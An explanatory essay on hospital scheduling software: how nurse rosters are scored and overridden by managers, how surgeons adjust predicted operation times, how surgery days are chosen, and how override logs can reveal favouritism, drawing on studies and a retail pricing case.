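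Many rosters can meet all the hard constraints, so the program scores them on five goals and looks for the lowest total. Four nurse managers and two informatics specialists agreed on the weights:

score = 0.30 × uneven workload + 0.25 × unmet requests + 0.20 × poor mix of experience + 0.15 × broken rules + 0.10 × over- or understaffing.

Suppose granting one nurse's request lowers the unmet-requests term by 0.04 but raises the uneven-workload term by 0.03. The score changes by −0.010 + 0.009 = −0.001, so the program grants the request. If the hospital raised the workload weight to 0.40 and shrank the others in proportion, the change would be about −0.009 + 0.012 = +0.003, and the program would refuse the request.

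Shia and colleagues reran the rosters with different weights. Raising the workload weight to 0.40 made workloads slightly more even but lowered the share of requests met from 84.6% to 79.3%. Raising the request weight to 0.35 increased that share to 89.1% but made workloads less even. A manager who keeps changing the same kind of assignment may disagree with the weights, and discussing the weights once would be better than swapping 40 shifts by hand every month.

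The study compared manual rosters from January to June 2023 with the software's rosters from July to December. Scheduling time fell from 32 hours a month to 6, and the error rate fell from 18.3% to 4.8%. The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed, though it seems unlikely that another change would have saved 26 hours a month.

The figures on fairness are less reliable. Nurses with under three years' experience made up 26.9% of the staff and reportedly worked 42.1% of night shifts before the change and 27.4% afterwards. But the underlying table gives the same number of shifts for these nurses, 69 before and 49 after, in all four categories of unpopular shift. It also lists only 164 night shifts in the first six months, which is less than one a night across eight departments, including intensive care and emergency.

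Shia and colleagues don't report how often managers edited the software's drafts. The software guarantees drafts that break no hard constraints, yet rosters still averaged 1.3 violations each after the switch to it, down from 12.7. Managers may have introduced these violations when they edited the drafts, perhaps to cover for someone who was ill, or the researchers may have counted violations differently from the software. They don't explain the discrepancy, which a log of both the draft and final rosters could have settled.

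### How managers change the drafts

Much of the work on a roster comes after the first version. In a survey reported in *Developing nurse and midwife centred rostering principles using co-design*, 13 roster managers said they spent about 5 hours a week writing rosters and about 2.5 hours a day reworking them.

*Optimization Automates Emergency Department Nurse Scheduling at Hartford Hospital*, by Na, Pauphilet and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of how managers adjust drafts made by software. The Connecticut hospital's emergency department began using optimisation software in March 2023, and each six-week roster covers about 200 nurses and 3,600 shifts. The software first proposes how many nurses each area needs, and managers can edit these numbers. Managers then generate several rosters with different priorities, edit and compare them, and announce the chosen roster three weeks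 before it starts.

The screen shows managers where shifts have too many or too few nurses. If a nurse later asks to change a shift, the manager can see whether this would leave a gap. If two nurses want to swap, the software checks whether the swap is feasible.

At first, researchers ran the rostering software themselves and sent the results to managers, who often needed changes because a nurse was unhappy or no longer available. This failed because waiting for the researchers caused delays, and managers without training in optimisation couldn't reshuffle the rosters by hand. Permission to change a roster is of little use if the manager can't repair the gaps each change creates. The team therefore built a tool that lets managers recalculate a roster themselves.

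Hartford's nursing leaders also rejected a larger recommendation from the software, made in 2021, to cut shifts by 8%. They were reluctant partly because staffing levels had been stable for decades and nurses cared more about quality of care than about cost. The researchers then added a penalty for departing from current staffing. This made the proposals easier to accept, but it also biases the software towards existing staffing levels even where they are wrong.

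At a 192-bed private hospital in Italy, a council of nurses discusses the draft rosters. Virgillito and Ledda attended six of its meetings in 2025 for *AI-Mediated Participation and People Sustainability* (2026). In one case, the draft showed that giving a nurse a particular weekend off would concentrate the following weeks' night shifts on a smaller group. The council agreed to a temporary swap and a rule for compensation, such as priority in the next roster. One nurse told the council, "Before I was just guessing. Now I understand." The study can't show how much of this was due to the software, because the hospital introduced the software and the council in the same project.

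*Shift nurses' work quality and job satisfaction* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared manual rosters from December 2022 with software-generated ones from December 2023 for 253 nurses on 14 Korean wards. The software's rosters gave nurses more weekends off and fewer sequences of a night shift, one day off and then an evening shift. This comparison can't show what managers would have changed in the software's drafts, or whether those changes would have been right.

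Override data are missing where they would be easiest to collect. The Taiwanese, Italian and Hartford studies don't report how many assignments managers changed, why they changed them, or which nurses ended up with more nights.

### Dividing patients among nurses

A roster lists who works, and a patient assignment lists which patients each of them looks after. Hartford's software places nurses in areas with different staffing targets. The target is one nurse for one or two patients in resuscitation, one for 12 patients with less urgent problems, and one for five patients in most other areas.

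Nurses with the same number of patients can have different amounts of work. Suppose two nurses have five patients each, but one nurse has a patient who is confused and keeps climbing out of bed. Software that uses only diagnoses would rate the two workloads as equal. The charge nurse can see the difference, but moving one of that nurse's patients would leave the other nurse with six.

These changes can't wait for a council meeting, so the charge nurse should be able to make them at once. The log can record each nurse's patients before and after. The Hartford, Italian and Taiwanese studies don't test software that matches nurses to individual patients, so it is still unclear whether staff improve such assignments by overriding them.

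### Asking a surgeon for an adjustment

An operating list depends on how long each operation will take. If the first operation overruns, later patients wait, staff work overtime, or the last patient goes home without surgery. Statistical models can predict durations from past cases, but a surgeon may know something about the patient that isn't in the model's data.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, by Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, proposes a way to use this knowledge. The hospital asks people how far the algorithm should move its forecast to account for information it doesn't have, instead of asking them for their own forecast. The paper calls their answer a private information adjustment.

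Suppose the software predicts 120 minutes for a hernia repair. The surgeon knows that the patient has scar tissue from an operation at another hospital, which isn't in the record, and expects it to add 25 minutes. If the software prompts for an adjustment, the surgeon enters "+25" and the forecast becomes 145 minutes.

If the software requires a complete forecast, the surgeon must also estimate how long an ordinary hernia repair takes, and that estimate may vary from day to day. A surgeon who puts it at 105 minutes on Monday and 135 on Thursday, and adds 25 minutes for a particular patient, would forecast 130 minutes on Monday and 160 on Thursday. If the surgeon enters only the 25-minute adjustment, the software estimates the ordinary time, which it does more consistently.

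Suppose the surgeon's random error has a standard deviation of 20 minutes for the ordinary repair and 10 minutes for the effect of the scar tissue. If the two errors are independent, the surgeon's forecast of the whole operation has a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for an adjustment that covers only the scar tissue.

The software can learn from past cases how much weight to give either answer, instead of accepting it in full. If facts known only to the surgeon typically change an operation's length by 15 minutes in either direction, the best rule is to move the prediction 31% of the way towards a complete forecast or, if the surgeon gives an adjustment instead, to apply 69% of it. The remaining error in estimating the effect of those facts is about 12 minutes with a complete forecast and 8 minutes with an adjustment. Variation that nobody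 can foresee adds further error in both cases.

Ibrahim, Kim and Tong prove that asking for an adjustment has a larger advantage when people make more random errors with information the algorithm already uses. The advantage shrinks when people also judge their private information erratically, and disappears if they are perfectly consistent. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions. Surgeons know far more about their task than those participants did, so their estimates for ordinary operations may vary less, which would make the advantage smaller.

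*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, suggests another reason to ask for an adjustment. It proposes that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they know anything extra. A surgeon who always weights the two equally would use only half of what they know about the scar tissue. On an ordinary case, the same surgeon would move the algorithm's good prediction halfway towards their own worse one.

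The question is useful only if the surgeon knows which information the model already uses. If the model's inputs include previous operations, a surgeon who adds 25 minutes for scar tissue may be counting its effect twice. The screen could list the main inputs beside the prediction.

Surgeons may also have reasons to give a misleading answer. Suppose an eight-hour (480-minute) list has three operations predicted to take 120, 150 and 120 minutes, with 30 minutes between them. The total is 450 minutes, so an extra 25 minutes still fits. A surgeon who adds 45 minutes to be safe pushes the total to 495, and the last patient may lose their place. A surgeon who wants to fit in another patient might understate the time instead.

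The hospital can detect both habits because it learns how long each operation took, whichever forecast it used. If the repair takes 150 minutes, the adjustment reduced the error from 30 minutes to 5. Over many cases, the hospital can see whether each surgeon's adjustments help and whether they are consistently too large. The check is imperfect because a surgeon with a longer slot may work more slowly.

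### Evidence from surgical forecasts

Physicians' forecasts do seem to contain useful information. *Is Expert Input Valuable?* (2019), a companion study by Ibrahim and Kim, used hospital data to compare physicians' forecasts of surgery duration, purely statistical predictions and combinations of the two. The combinations did best. Simple corrections to the physicians' forecasts worked about as well, so a hospital without a sophisticated model could start with those. For example, if a surgeon's operations usually run 15% over the estimate, the scheduler could add 15% to each estimate.

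Physicians may not combine the two sources well on their own. Fügener and Schiffels (2021), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Surgery Planning*, study an arrangement in which the AI advises and the physician makes the final prediction. They note that people who receive advice generally give too much weight to their own estimates. With an adjustment, the software can do the weighting instead.

In 2021 Strömblad and colleagues published a randomised trial at a New York cancer centre of a machine-learning model that predicted how long operations would take. Its predictions were off by about 50 minutes on average, compared with 59 for the usual scheduling method. The trial didn't test whether surgeons could have improved the predictions further using information the model lacked.

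*Development and evaluation of an operative case length prediction model* (2026) used records of 55,495 operations by 299 surgeons and compared its model with the one built into the hospital's record system. A comparison on past records can measure how accurate the predictions are, but not how surgeons would respond to them.

### Choosing the day of surgery

A hospital can also leave the decision to staff and show them its consequences. *The Design and Implementation of a Broadly Applicable Algorithm* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule-based tool that Stanford's children's hospital introduced in July 2020 to keep too many surgical patients from needing the same unit on the same day. The underlying rule picks the day with the fewest planned admissions from those when the surgeon and patient are free and the wait is medically acceptable. The tool shows schedulers a calendar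 coloured by the number of admissions, and they offer the patient a few of the quieter days.

In a simulation of 2019, following the rule every time reduced the relative day-to-day variation in admissions to intensive care by 35%. In real use, the variation was 7% lower from August to December 2020 than in the same months a year earlier, and 18% lower from January to March 2021. In the ordinary children's wards, variation rose in the first period and fell in the second. The pandemic makes these comparisons uncertain.

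Xie and colleagues suggest that schedulers' "human execution errors" could be one reason for weaker results in practice. But a scheduler who chooses a busy day because it is the only day a parent can take leave hasn't made an error. The hospital could tell how many choices of busy days were mistakes only if it recorded the schedulers' reasons.

Rejected schedules can also reveal constraints that the designers missed. Xie and colleagues describe how a program at Massachusetts General Hospital scheduled surgeons at times when they had teaching or administrative duties. The team spent six months adding constraints and negotiating changes to surgeons' schedules. Another hospital stopped using its scheduling tool because the hospital was opening and converting operating and recovery rooms faster than anyone could update the tool.

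### What retail managers' overrides show

Companies outside health care have better data on managers who override algorithms. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, studied price recommendations for clearance sales at the fashion retailer Zara. According to IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023), following the recommendations raised clearance revenue by almost 6% in a pilot. After the wider launch, managers sometimes ignored more than half of the recommendations, often by cutting prices sooner or further than the software advised. Managers who ignored more of the recommendations earned less revenue.

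Part of the reason was that managers and the software had different goals. Weekly reports showed managers how much stock remained, so they tried to sell it quickly, while the software sometimes kept prices up to earn more over the whole sale. Managers were also more likely to override the software when they had too many recommendations to check.

Zara then gave managers clearer feedback on revenue, and those who had overridden the software most began to follow it more. According to a passage quoted by the UCLA Anderson Review, the improvement came from "small changes on the information presented to managers" rather than from changes to the underlying optimisation.

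Similarly, if a ward's rostering screen highlights unfilled shifts but hides how many nights each nurse has worked, a manager will probably fill the gaps by asking whoever usually says yes. Showing both figures might prevent this without making overrides any harder.

The financial result transfers less well. Zara could judge prices mainly by revenue, while a roster has to balance safe staffing, rest, fairness and personal needs. A ward manager may know that two nurses can't work together or that someone's father is dying. An override for such a reason could be right even if it worsens the roster's score. Shop staffing is closer to hospital rostering than pricing is, because moving one worker's shift also affects another worker. *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (Kwon, Raman and Tamayo, 2022) studies that setting.

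Whether a hospital describes its software as AI may also affect overrides. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports that managers made larger adjustments after poor forecasts from AI than after equally poor ones from traditional models. A ward manager could similarly overreact to one bad roster because it came from "the AI".

### Applying the four design choices

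The arrangements below are suggestions based on these cases, and no trial has tested them as a set.

| | Roster | Patient assignment | Operating list |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody acts | The draft waits for approval until the notice deadline, then goes out as provisional | The draft takes effect when the shift starts | The predicted duration stands |
| Who may change it | The ward manager, or two nurses who agree to a swap that meets the hard constraints | The charge nurse | The surgeon adjusts the duration; the theatre manager decides the order |
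| When to ask for a reason | When someone gets more nights or weekends without agreeing, or a change breaks a hard constraint | Afterwards, if the same nurse keeps getting extra work | When the adjustment is large |
| What the log compares | Nights, weekends, overtime and requests met for each nurse, in the draft and the final roster | Each nurse's patients before and after | Predicted, adjusted and actual times, and which patients moved |

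The defaults follow from the act-or-wait rule. Holding a draft roster for a week does little harm, but publishing it late harms everyone who needs to arrange childcare. *The effect of schedule management empowerment on hospital attractivity and nurses’ loyalty*, a 2026 French study, reports that French law restricts changes to a roster in the 15 days before it starts. In the study, 75% of nurses who got their final roster only 15 days ahead were dissatisfied, while all those who got it three to six months ahead were satisfied. A patient assignment can't wait, because every patient needs a nurse when the shift begins.

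Nurses want a say in these decisions. In Renggli, Gerlach and colleagues' *Integrating Nurse Preferences Into AI-Based Scheduling Systems*, a 2025 study of Swiss focus groups, 18 of 21 participants emphasised fairness and participation, and 8 worried about unreliable software or losing human oversight. At the Taiwanese hospital, a committee reviews warnings about unfair rosters each month, but only one of its 13 members is an elected nurse representative, and eight are nursing managers.

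Letting nurses swap shifts gives them some control, but they don't always agree to swaps freely. *Informal Digital Coordination of Nurse Shift Swaps in a Saudi Tertiary Hospital*, a 2026 interview study, raises the problem of "coercive reciprocal expectations", where a nurse feels obliged to return a favour. It also suggests that new or less well-connected nurses may find it harder to arrange swaps. Software could let nurses decline swaps privately and could offer open shifts to all qualified nurses, rather than only to friends of the manager or a colleague.

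### Finding out who gained and who lost

Favouritism is a long-standing complaint about manual rosters. *Exploring nurse perspectives on AI-based shift scheduling* notes that personal relationships can influence who gets which shifts. A hospital that uses rostering software should check whether the software's draft roster favours particular staff, as well as whether managers' changes do.

Suppose two wards each have ten junior and ten senior nurses, and each ward has 100 night shifts to fill.

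| | Juniors' nights in the draft | Juniors' nights in the final roster |
|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 50 | 60 |
| Ward B | 70 | 60 |

The final rosters on Wards A and B look equally unfair to junior nurses. On Ward A, the manager created the imbalance by changing the software's draft. On Ward B, the software's draft had a larger imbalance, which the manager halved. If the hospital kept only the final rosters, it might tell both managers to stop changing the drafts, which would make Ward B's rosters less fair.

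Even a 70–30 split doesn't prove unfairness, because some junior nurses may have asked for nights for the higher pay. The log should therefore also show whether each nurse wanted the shift. Reviewers should look at several rosters together, since a nurse may take extra nights this month in return for fewer next month.

Favouritism can also enter through the software's inputs. The Taiwanese system gives each nurse a "professionalism score", 35% of which comes from performance evaluations, and balances it against fatigue when assigning work. If a higher score leads to better shifts, a manager who favours someone in an evaluation also favours them in later rosters, without editing the draft rosters. In the EU, using personal traits this way could also put the software in the AI Act's high-risk category.

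Explanations can help nurses challenge such decisions. The Taiwanese system shows nurses which factors influenced its assignments, and one manager said this had reduced complaints. But an explanation of the software's choice doesn't account for a manager's later changes. Each nurse should be able to see the original assignment, the final one and a short reason for any change that increased their burden.

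The reason for an override should be worded carefully because it may concern someone else. A nurse who takes over a Saturday night shouldn't learn that a colleague is having fertility treatment. "Another nurse's urgent personal need" is enough, provided that someone outside the ward can check the details if the same colleague keeps benefiting. The log can also record that the nurse who took the shift has priority in the next roster, as the Italian council did, so that the manager doesn't have to remember the favour.
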